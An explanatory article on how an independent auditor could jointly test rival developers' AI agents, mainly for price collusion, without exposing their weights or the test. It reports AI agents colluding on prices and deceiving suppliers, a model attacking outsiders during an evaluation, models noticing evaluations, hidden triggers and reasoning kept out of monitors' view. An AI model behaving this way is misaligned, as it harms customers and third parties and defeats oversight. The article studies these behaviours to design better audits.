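# How an auditor can test several developers' AI models together without exposing their weights

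## What a joint confidential audit is and why one developer cannot do it alone

A joint confidential audit tests how AI systems from competing developers behave toward one another. An independent organisation, the auditor, runs the systems together and reports the result. Each developer's model stays hidden from the auditor and the other developers, and the auditor's test stays hidden from every developer. Nobody appears to have carried out a complete joint audit. The confidential pilots known by December 2026 each involved a single developer's model, so the joint audit remains a proposal that combines parts engineers have tried separately.

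A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Computing an answer from the weights is called inference. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. Developers of proprietary models therefore keep the weights on machines they control and sell access through an interface. A customer's program sends text over the network, and the developer's computers do the inference and send text back.

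An agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes a repeating loop in which the agent plans, acts and observes the outcome. Software called the harness runs this loop. It converts the model's output into actions, such as placing an order, and feeds the results back as new text. Further software, the scaffold, can add tools and memory. Whoever deploys the agent also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before anything else. Because the harness, scaffold and system prompt can differ, two companies that license the same model can end up with quite different agents.

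Agents from different companies have only begun to interact. Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers. Reid and colleagues note that the suppliers' negotiators are still human, but expect both sides to use agents before long.

### Faults that appear only in combination

An example from German petrol stations predates language-model agents. Economists found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did (summarized in Lee, 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*). An inspector who examined only one station's software could easily have missed the effect.

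Agents that are each safe may still be unsafe together, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute study of systems that a single organisation runs. One agent's error can become another's input, or several agents can reinforce the same mistake. When the agents belong to different companies, their goals can also conflict, and pricing is the obvious place to look for problems.

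Lee looked there directly. The experiment put four language models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, in charge of prices in a simulated market with four sellers. Each seller's cost was 1.00 per unit. Ordinary competition would bring the price to about 1.33, and a cartel would choose about 2.05. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions mentioned neither cooperation nor undercutting. Lee ran eleven line-ups of sellers, twenty times each for 200 rounds, and scored the last 50 rounds on an index of profit:

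index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Zero means the profit of ordinary competition and one means the profit of a perfect cartel.

If DeepSeek had tested its model only against copies of itself, it would have recorded an index of 0.24, with half the runs close to competitive. But when two DeepSeek sellers shared a market with two sellers using Google's Gemini, the DeepSeek sellers' index was 0.87. Testing Anthropic's Claude only against copies would have been misleading in the opposite direction, since its index was 0.79 among copies but 0.27 for the Claude sellers in a market shared with DeepSeek. Developers also can't predict the index of a mixed market by averaging their separate results, because Gemini and Claude scored 0.72 and 0.79 in separate markets but 0.92 together.

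Whether prices settled depended heavily on whether OpenAI's GPT model took part. They settled in 102 of 120 runs without it and in 11 of 100 runs with it. Blame was also hard to assign. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini held the price up, while DeepSeek followed at a few cents less and collected more of the profit. An auditor looking for the seller that gained most would have picked DeepSeek rather than Gemini.

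These results come from each provider's cheapest model, with reasoning turned down as far as the interface allowed, one set of instructions and one kind of market. On Lee's main statistical test, none of the seven mixing effects remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The evidence for these effects is a pattern across markets, while the evidence for the effect on stability is much stronger. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that mixing models of different sizes can strengthen collusion, with the larger model anchoring a high price and the smaller one following.

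Findings of this kind also become outdated quickly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, set three models to manage competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another under pseudonyms. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. By late September the three models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no collusion in four games, though all three deceived their suppliers. Two of the models were newer versions and the third came from a different company, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered.

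### The joint evaluation gap

Lee and Andon Labs ran rival models side by side without needing any developer's secrets. A developer could already do the same by buying access to its competitors' public models, which raises the question of what a more elaborate audit would add.

One developer cannot do the audit alone partly because the public model it can buy access to is not the full agent a rival puts into a market. The developer has to guess at the rival's system prompt, harness and tools, and it cannot test unreleased models at all. A provider can also change a public model during the test. Lee collected the runs on two consecutive days and could not rule out such a change in between. Mixing Gemini with GPT appeared to lower collusion on the first day and raise it on the second. That may well be chance, since each day had only ten runs of that pairing, but an outsider who works through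 an interface has no sure way to tell.

Reid and colleagues call the underlying problem the joint evaluation gap, meaning that no single participant can evaluate the combined system of agents. They say it arises because some behaviour emerges only when the agents interact, and each company can inspect only its own side. A company cannot examine the other agent's design, configuration or running state, and the two companies' logs are not linked. Their "participants" are the organisations that deploy agents, which need not be the laboratories that train the models. The problem is at least as serious for the laboratories, because their rivals also keep model weights secret.

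As a fallback, a company can simulate a range of plausible counterparties, perhaps using copies of its own agent, and test against those. Reid and colleagues accept this where no shared test exists or the other parties are not known in advance, but they rate it below joint testing because the result depends heavily on the company's assumptions about how others build their agents. Lee's figures give some idea of how wrong such assumptions can be.

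This weakness matters more for testing propensity than capability. Reid and colleagues define capability as whether an agent can do something, and propensity as whether it will do it under the conditions of real use. A developer can learn a good deal about capability in-house. But an agent's propensity to keep prices high depends partly on what the other seller does, and a stand-in may behave differently from that seller.

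They propose that companies sharing a marketplace or platform would sign an agreement obliging each of them to take part in joint tests, and that the platform would provide an isolated environment, close to real conditions, in which to run them. The report calls this testing "mandatory", meaning binding under the participants' own agreement. It does not call for legislation or make any other policy recommendations. A platform cannot simply buy such an environment, because arenas that can host agents from several independent organisations are among the open problems Reid and colleagues list, and the methods are still under development.

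They do not insist that a neutral body run the tests, but their account of price collusion gives a reason to want one. Most of the failures they describe hurt the company that deployed the agent. Collusion usually profits that company at its customers' expense, so the company has little incentive to look for evidence that its own agent is keeping prices up.

### Who holds which secret

Testing real agents together involves information that their owners keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, examine the case of one developer and one evaluator. A privacy problem exists when one side needs information that the other wants to keep private. They call it a mutual privacy problem when this holds in both directions, and argue that existing arrangements for outside testing neglect the evaluator's side of the problem.

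In a joint audit, some of what one party wants to see is what another wants to keep secret. The auditor would like to read a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate text it produces before its answer, which a developer may withhold from customers. The developer would like to read any code that will run beside its weights, which the auditor would rather not show. Between one developer and one auditor, secrets can leak in two directions. Adding two more developers raises that to twelve, six of them between direct competitors.

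Two more parties come in if the test moves to shared machines: the host that operates them and the company that made the processors.

| Party | Part in the audit | Secrets it holds | What exposure would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer | Supplies a model and the agent built on it | Weights, inference code, system prompts, hidden reasoning | Weights and code together let a rival run the model. Code can also reveal its architecture; prompts and reasoning can reveal methods and safeguards |
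| Auditor | Designs the test, runs it, reports the result | Test prompts, scoring code | A developer could train its model to pass. Some test material, for example on cyberattacks, is dangerous in itself |
| Host | Operates the building and the machines | None of the secrets above, but it has physical control of the machines that process them | A dishonest or careless operator could copy everyone's secrets at once |
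| Hardware maker | Makes the processors that protect the test | The keys behind its chips' signed statements about what software is running | A forger could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one |

The table simplifies a little. The system prompt often belongs to the business that deploys the agent rather than the laboratory that trained the model, and then that business has a stake in the audit too. Developers may also want to hide which version of a model is under test. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a company could be tempted to submit a well-behaved version for evaluation and sell a different one. They suggest that giving each version an arbitrary identifier could let an evaluator confirm that the tested and sold versions match without learning anything else about the model.

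The parties can keep these secrets apart in three technical ways. The auditor can call each model through its developer's interface, so that the weights stay with the developer. The parties can load the models and the test into enclaves, which are hardware-isolated parts of a computer with encrypted memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Or they can use cryptography to compute the result jointly without showing one another their inputs. A real facility might well combine these methods.

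### A market with one buyer and two sellers

In an invented example, developers A, B and C each supply an agent to a simulated purchasing market. A's agent is the buyer, and B's and C's are the sellers. In every round, the buyer asks for a quote on the same batch of goods, each seller names a price, and the buyer chooses between them. Both sellers see the prices from earlier rounds but cannot message each other. The auditor wants to know whether the sellers coordinate on price.

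Say a batch costs either seller 100 to supply, and two sellers in real competition would end up quoting around 105. In the test both quote 130, round after round. The agents may have settled there by reacting to each other's past prices, which economists call tacit collusion. They may be signalling less obviously, for instance through the last digits of their quotes. Or they may not be coordinating, because B's and C's system prompts each happen to require a 30 percent markup over cost.

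The price record alone may not show which of these explanations is right. The two system prompts would quickly confirm or rule out the last one, and the hidden reasoning might help with the others, though Lee warns that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price. B and C will not show each other their prompts or hidden reasoning. If the auditor tells them in advance which price patterns its scoring code looks for, either developer could train its agent to avoid those patterns and keep charging 130 in some other way.

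## Designing the test and deciding how much access it needs

The auditor in the purchasing example runs the software that carries quotes between the agents, so it can experiment as well as read the price record. For one round, it can replace C's quote of 130 with 110 and see how B responds. If B's system prompt fixes a 30 percent markup, B will keep quoting 130. If the two agents have been keeping prices up by reacting to each other, B will probably cut its price for a few rounds and then raise it again. Economists treat this pattern of punishment and recovery as a sign of collusion.

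To test for signals in the last digits, the auditor needs a different experiment, scrambling those digits before showing each quote to the other seller. A fall in prices would suggest that the digits carried signals, but wouldn't prove it, because scrambling also makes small price cuts harder to detect, which could disrupt ordinary tacit collusion too.

### The least access that answers the question

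Both experiments need only black-box access, in which the auditor sends text to a model and reads its replies. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say grey-box access also includes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, some of its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and fine-tuning, which is further training on data the auditor supplies. White-box access gives the auditor all the activations, as well as gradients, which show how a small change in the input or the weights would change the output.

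An auditor has good reason to ask for as little of this access as the question allows, since each addition exposes more of the developer's work. For price coordination, transcripts and altered quotes will usually be enough, though they are weaker evidence of motive. A model's written reasoning is the obvious place to look for a motive, but tests described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggest that it is becoming less informative. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A seller with that ability could perhaps work out a pricing scheme without writing any of it down.

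Activations might then help, because the auditor could record a seller's activations as it reads its rival's quotes, with and without the suspicious digits, and look for a consistent difference. The auditor could then suppress that difference and see whether prices fall. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes several such methods for single models, including "steering vectors", which push a model's activations in a chosen direction and so change its behaviour. Using these methods to find a signal passing between two rival models would be a research project, so an auditor should try scrambling the digits first.

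Fine-tuning access lets the auditor test whether good behaviour survives modification. Suppose B's agent prices competitively as delivered, and a wholesaler then trains it on ten years of its own sales records. The auditor could imitate this by fine-tuning the agent on invented records and comparing its behaviour in the same market before and after. Charnock and colleagues consider this access especially valuable where customers can modify the model themselves. If B doesn't offer fine-tuning to anyone, the auditor has little reason to ask for it.

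The hardest case is a model with a hidden trigger, such as a phrase in the buyer's request that switches coordination on. Charnock and colleagues point out that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding such backdoors, because sampling cannot cover all the text a model might receive. Access to gradients can narrow the search for the trigger.

In a joint audit, if developers A and B reveal next-word probabilities but C refuses, the auditor can compare all three models using only the access C allows. The developers therefore need to agree on access before any of them signs.

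### What deeper access puts at risk

The most detailed attempt to set access against risk comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, present an Access–Risk Matrix. Each row is a type of access an evaluator might have, such as sending queries, reading a model's internals or changing them. The columns are seven categories of risk:

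- model theft
- capability reconstruction, where someone learns enough about the methods to build a similar model
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that outlasts the evaluation

An eighth column, weaponisation, covers what an attacker might do afterwards and is treated as an outcome. The number of access types differs between the summary (six), the main text (seven) and the matrix, which has eight rows partly because it separates training data from evaluation data.

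A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. "Medium" means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. Hurel and colleagues based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. They consulted 39 experts, some from AI laboratories. They call the ratings indicative and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how dangerous outside access looks, although the paper argues for making such access workable.

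The table below lists four questions about the example market and the least access an auditor would likely need to answer each one. The ratings in the last column come from the nearest row of the matrix and leave out weaponisation.

| Question about the sellers | Least access | What the auditor does | Risks that Hurel and colleagues rate high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they keep prices up together? | Black-box | Alters a quote and scores the quotes that follow | Jailbreaks |
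| Do they signal in a way transcripts don't show? | Grey-box (activations) | Compares activations, then alters them | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Does good behaviour survive a customer's fine-tuning? | Grey-box (fine-tuning) | Runs the same market before and after | Model manipulation, jailbreaks, lasting access |
| Does a hidden trigger switch coordination on? | White-box (gradients) | Searches for text that sets it off | Model theft, accidental exposure |

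The theft rating probably overstates the danger of the activation test, because Hurel and colleagues put reading a few activations in the same category as reading the weights. An auditor who receives selected activations through an interface gets much less than a copy of the model. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer even fairly deep access this way while keeping the weights on its own servers.

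Sources also draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Charnock and colleagues place a model's raw reasoning under black-box access and include the system prompt in the minimum information a developer might share. Hurel and colleagues, who borrow the same three levels, place both under the middle level. A contract that promised "black-box access" could therefore leave the auditor of the example market without the system prompts. A contract that listed each item by name would be safer.

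The matrix was built for one developer dealing with one evaluator. Hurel and colleagues expect deployments that combine several models to create risks the matrix does not yet capture. Charnock and colleagues mention that an evaluator who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, a risk that applies directly to a joint audit.

### Why the developers should not see the test

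The seven risk categories cover only harm to the developer and omit the risk that a developer learns the details of the auditor's test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this risk with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in certain cars detected the official test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and controlled emissions properly only during the test. They suggest that Volkswagen could not have written such precise software if it had known less about the test procedure.

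An AI developer might not need software to recognise the test, since it usually knows when an evaluation is happening and controls the model throughout. If B learned that the auditor averages prices over the last 50 rounds, for instance, it could train its agent to lower prices in those rounds. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, were worried enough about exposure to test OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and hold back the fully private one.

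Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from checking its quality, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. They suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, or that the level of secrecy could depend on how sensitive the material is. The auditor could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its scoring code before the first run, then publish the code itself after retiring the test. Anyone could then confirm that the auditor hadn't changed the scoring after seeing the results.

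The other drawback is that the auditor loses the developer's expertise. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can instead give an evaluator more access and information, even if the evaluator then spends time rediscovering what the developer already knew. Their argument seems even stronger for a joint audit, because a developer that helped design the test would have an advantage over its rivals.

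Developers need to know the message format, the market rules and the available tools, because their agents can't take part without them. The auditor can withhold the costs and demand it will use, the quotes it plans to alter and the scoring.

### How many runs it takes

A fuller audit would try each model in each role, instead of always having A buy from B and C. Any of the three models could be the buyer. If the two sellers are interchangeable and may be copies of the same model, there are six possible pairs of sellers: AA, BB, CC, AB, AC and BC. That makes 3 × 6 = 18 line-ups, of which three use one developer's model throughout and 15 mix developers.

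Each line-up needs many runs, because the same agents can behave differently from one run to the next. Say the auditor calls a run coordinated when the average price stays above a limit it fixed beforehand, and that 5 percent of runs in some comparison line-up cross it. It wants to notice if another line-up does so 10 percent of the time. The usual formula for the number of runs in each line-up is:

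n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the two line-ups are really the same. The 0.842 gives the test 80 percent power, so that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. The sum is then

(0.730 + 0.312)² ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 435

and 18 line-ups need 7,830 runs. At 200 rounds a run, with each of the three agents acting at least once a round, that is about 4.7 million calls to the models. The rounds within a run can't stand in for extra runs, because each price responds to the ones before it.

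Even this many runs is too few if the auditor compares 17 line-ups with a single baseline. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the auditor should expect roughly one false alarm even if no line-up differs from the baseline. Dividing the 5 percent equally among the comparisons corrects for this, but it raises the requirement to about 807 runs per line-up, or about 14,500 in total including the baseline. Lee's mixing effects were not statistically significant after a correction for the same problem.

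The number of tests grows quickly as models are added. With M models there are M²(M + 1) ÷ 2 line-ups, and this total is multiplied by the number of market settings the auditor wants to test separately.

| What the audit covers | Models | Line-ups | Runs at 435 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers | 3 | 18 | 7,830 |
| Four developers | 4 | 40 | 17,400 |
| Five developers | 5 | 75 | 32,625 |
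| Three developers, two versions each | 6 | 126 | 54,810 |
| The same six models in four market settings | 6 | 126 in each setting | 219,240 |

Auditors also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. The smallest audit in the table would require 392 runs a day over 20 days, or 1,566 a day over five.

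### Getting by with fewer

The auditor can save the most runs by asking a narrower question. If A's model will only ever buy and the others will only ever sell, the auditor can keep A as the buyer and compare the BC market with BB and CC, which takes 1,305 runs for the three line-ups. If any of the three models could be the buyer but the choice probably makes little difference to the sellers, the auditor can divide each seller pair's 435 runs equally among the buyers. That takes 2,610 runs but could miss a pair that coordinates only when it faces one particular buyer.

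Another option is to screen the line-ups first. The auditor gives each of the 18 line-ups 50 runs, 900 in all, and follows up any with four or more coordinated runs. A line-up whose true rate is 10 percent would pass this screen about 75 percent of the time, so the auditor would miss about a quarter of the line-ups they are looking for. A line-up at 5 percent would pass about 24 percent of the time. If four line-ups pass, testing them and a baseline with 435 new runs each brings the total to 3,075.

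The auditor can also record more than a yes or no from each run. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in the average price, with the same power and false-alarm rate, takes about 63 runs per line-up, or 1,134 for all 18. But an average can hide a few runs in which the sellers coordinated heavily, and a competition authority may care about those runs in particular.

Deeper access can also reduce the number of runs needed. Bucknall and colleagues note that next-word probabilities reduce the need for repeated sampling, since the auditor can read how likely an answer is directly. In the market, this works for one decision at a time. The auditor could freeze the price history at round 150 and read the probability that B quotes 130 next, but could not get the probability of a whole 200-round run that way. These probabilities can also reveal details of the model's architecture.

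The experiments that have mixed developers' models so far are much smaller than any of these designs. Four models can fill Lee's four seller positions in 35 ways. Lee tried eleven: each model with its own copies, each pair of models two against two, and all four together. That is a sensible sample, but on a yes-or-no measure, 20 runs of each combination could reliably detect a rise from 5 percent to roughly 40 percent, and not a rise to anything near 10 percent. Lee's profit index records more detail than a yes-or-no measure, so the experiment could detect smaller effects than this suggests. Andon Labs found no collusion in four games, but even if half of all such games ended in collusion, four in a row without any would occur about one time in sixteen.

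### Whether the result would hold outside the test

Even with enough runs and perfect secrecy, the auditor's result would describe only its own simulated market. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a call for proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, says that environments for studying many agents should be scalable, high-fidelity, externally valid, safe and secure, and reproducible. The Foundation also says that the lack of realistic, reproducible testbeds is holding the field back.

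The example market does badly on most of them. Scalability requires a realistic number of agents with a suitable variety of tools, and the market has only three agents. Two sellers can easily keep track of each other, so a result from two sellers may not apply to a market with ten.

A test has fidelity if it captures how frontier agents really behave. The Foundation wants the agents to interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and ways to communicate. A company's pricing agent might look up competitors' prices online, remember last year's contract and ask a manager for approval. An agent without memory can't retaliate for something that happened last quarter, and a 50-round run will miss coordination that takes 100 rounds to form. To save computing, the Foundation suggests using distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate the large ones.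 In a joint audit, each developer would have to distill its own, because Hurel and colleagues count distillation by outsiders as model theft. The auditor would then have to check that each distilled model sets prices the way the original does.

External validity, as the Foundation uses the term, requires a principled account of when to trust conclusions from the simulation and when not to. In the example, the auditor would vary costs, demand and instructions, and report where the coordination stops. Each variation adds a market setting to the table of runs. Reproducibility is easier to arrange if the developers agree to freeze their model versions and the auditor keeps complete logs.

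A simulated market can still pose safety risks, because realistic tools can reach real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident from July in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, attempted a software supply chain attack on people who had nothing to do with the test. In replications, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation.

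The opposite mistake is harder to design around. A model may correctly suspect a test and behave better because of it. 凤凰网 reports that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. Hiding the test from the developers doesn't solve the problem, because these models can suspect a test without their developers' help, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test.

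A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, discusses a separate measurement that Anthropic made using the model's internals. A judge model linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or even in which direction.

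An auditor can partly measure the effect of suspicion by running two versions of the market, one with obvious signs of a test, such as costs of exactly 100 and sellers named B and C, and another built from real purchasing records. If coordination is much rarer in the first version, suspicion is probably affecting the result. If the rates match, the model may have suspected both. The auditor can also ask the models directly which version is real. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) made a similar check when they studied four models as simulated research assistants, analysing how well each could tell an evaluation from real use.

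Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence in that case. If B and C keep quoting 130 when their reasoning mentions a possible test, that is worth reporting, but if they quote 105, the auditor learns much less about what they would charge a real customer.

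## Running the audit through each developer's own interface

The simplest way to run the purchasing market is to leave every model where it is. The auditor runs the market on its own computer, and a program called a broker carries messages between the market and the three developers' interfaces. The agents never connect to one another directly.

Before the first run, each developer gives the auditor an account and names a fixed version of its model. A round then goes like this:

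1. A's agent asks for a quote, and the broker checks that the message fits the agreed format.
2. The broker sends the request to B and C at the same time, along with the prices from earlier rounds.
3. It waits for both quotes, so that neither seller can react to the other within the round.
4. It logs the true quotes, makes any alteration the test calls for and passes both prices to A.
5. A's agent chooses a seller and asks for the next batch in the same reply.

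The broker has to keep a separate price history for each agent. If it changes C's price from 130 to 110, B's copy should show 110, but C's copy should still show 130 because C would notice the change.

Speed shouldn't be an obstacle. If each reply takes ten seconds, a round takes about 20 seconds and a 200-round run about 67 minutes. To finish 7,830 runs in 20 days, the auditor would need about 18 markets running at once, day and night.

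The developers also have to decide where to host the harness and system prompt. If B hosts its whole agent behind the interface, both stay private, and the auditor has to infer the prompt's contents from B's quotes. If the auditor runs the harness, it can read the prompt and hold it constant, but B has to trust the auditor not to share the prompt.

### What an interface can offer

This arrangement is a form of structured access, which the researcher Toby Shevlane set out in 2022. The developer keeps the model's weights private and lets people use the model through an interface that permits some operations and blocks others. Shevlane wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from becoming widely available while still allowing safe uses. An auditor often needs the same kind of interface, but with fewer restrictions than a customer's.

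Some developers already provide an interface for outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave them early versions of GPT-5. Testers working on cyberattacks and biology tried the model with and without its safeguards, and several organisations could read its hidden reasoning. Where necessary, OpenAI also agreed not to store the testers' prompts or the model's replies (zero data retention).

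Other kinds of access are less common. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a fraction of public interfaces return next-word probabilities. A developer could also offer activations and fine-tuning through the interface, but the auditor would have to trust that the activations came from the model under test and that the fine-tuning was applied to it.

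The contract may restrict the auditor more than the interface does. OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts OpenAI released treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential information. If B and C both used such terms, the auditor would need permission from both to publish even one round between their unreleased models, and either could refuse. An auditor should agree on publication terms with the developers before anyone knows the results.

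### What the developers can see and change

The broker design protects the weights and the auditor's scoring code, but not the test prompts, because a developer's servers have to read a prompt to answer it. After one run, B could know the market's rules and every price the broker showed its agent. B can promise zero retention, but the auditor can't check from outside whether B keeps the text.

This is also a commercial problem for an auditor that runs as a business. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that secret prompts could be such an auditor's intellectual property.

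A developer can also treat the auditor differently from its customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that a dishonest provider might detect and evade test queries, or randomly mix in answers from another model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls for audit prompts that are indistinguishable from ordinary traffic. That would be difficult here, because the audit sends millions of similar messages about the same market, and a developer can hardly switch off safeguards for an account without knowing whose it is. For public models, the auditor could repeat some runs through an ordinary customer account and compare the results, if the terms of service allow it.

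Substitution does more damage in a joint audit than in an ordinary one, because each agent's behaviour depends on the others. If C secretly serves a model that always undercuts, B's prices will probably fall in response, and both sellers will look competitive. C could also serve a model that holds prices high and draws B into coordinating. B therefore has its own reason to want proof of which model C is running.

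### Checking which model answers

Several research groups have built statistical tests for this, mostly to catch companies that charge for one model and quietly serve a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), one of the most recent, relies on the fact that a model tends to assign slightly lower probability to another model's writing than to its own.

The tester first obtains the weights of the model the provider claims to be serving. It then feeds each reply through that model and notes the probability the model gives to each token, the word or piece of a word that comes next. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. Each reply gets a score:

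z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) ÷ √(expected variance of the surprise)

A reply that the claimed model wrote should usually score near zero. But honest providers use different settings, especially for temperature, which controls how random the replies are. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores centre on zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. Mei and colleagues set the limit by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit was between five and eight replies out of 200, depending on the model and the length of the replies.

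They tried the test on two models with public weights, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Across 26 ordinary, apparently honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. They then simulated providers that answered a tenth of requests with a different model. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, original model and reply length. Each check cost less than 16 cents in interface charges and took a few minutes on one processor.

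The results for Qwen3.8-27B show where the test works badly:

| Model answering a tenth of requests | Detected, short replies | Detected, longer replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relative with a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
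| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last row is closest to the substitution an auditor should worry about, because a developer cheating in a joint audit would serve an older or better-behaved version of its own model from its own machines. With longer replies, the test detected that substitution at most 7 percent of the time, even with 400 requests or with a quarter of the replies coming from the older model.

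Even a perfect version of this test would not help much with proprietary models, because it needs the claimed model's weights. If the auditor had those, it could run the model itself. System prompts also complicate the test. It flagged one service that openly adds its own system prompt in 79 percent of checks with short replies and 99 percent with longer ones. Agents in the purchasing market would all have system prompts, so the test would have to allow for them.

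Chauvin and colleagues test only whether a model has changed, which doesn't require access to its weights. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it switches between two or more. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie. To find such prompts, the tester sends many very short ones three times each and keeps those that get different answers. The tester then samples the chosen prompts 50 times as a baseline, and later sends five of them three times each and compares the answers with the baseline.

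On small open models, the method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial interfaces daily for 23 days, eight showed a lasting change. In one case, the provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one. An earlier study from the same group, *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), used next-word probabilities to track 189 interfaces for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive.

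These changes need not be dishonest. Chauvin and colleagues mention faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, degraded 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

A change detector would be useful for the market but easy to fool. It can't find a substitution that was in place from the first request. It also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester couldn't see the first token. The auditor might therefore need access to the reasoning to use it. Its prompts look nothing like a negotiation over a batch of goods, so a developer could recognise them and send them to the original model while sending the market's messages to another.

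The auditor can at least limit the harm from honest changes. It can shuffle the line-ups instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that a change affects all of them about equally. It can also run the same line-up 63 times at the start and 63 times at the end, which would usually reveal a shift of half a standard deviation in the average price.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

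The best-known test between rival developers used ordinary interfaces. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI reached Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, according to its report, *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

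OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a system prompt well when a user tried to talk them out of it, slightly better than its own o3. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more things up. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest scheming rates overall.

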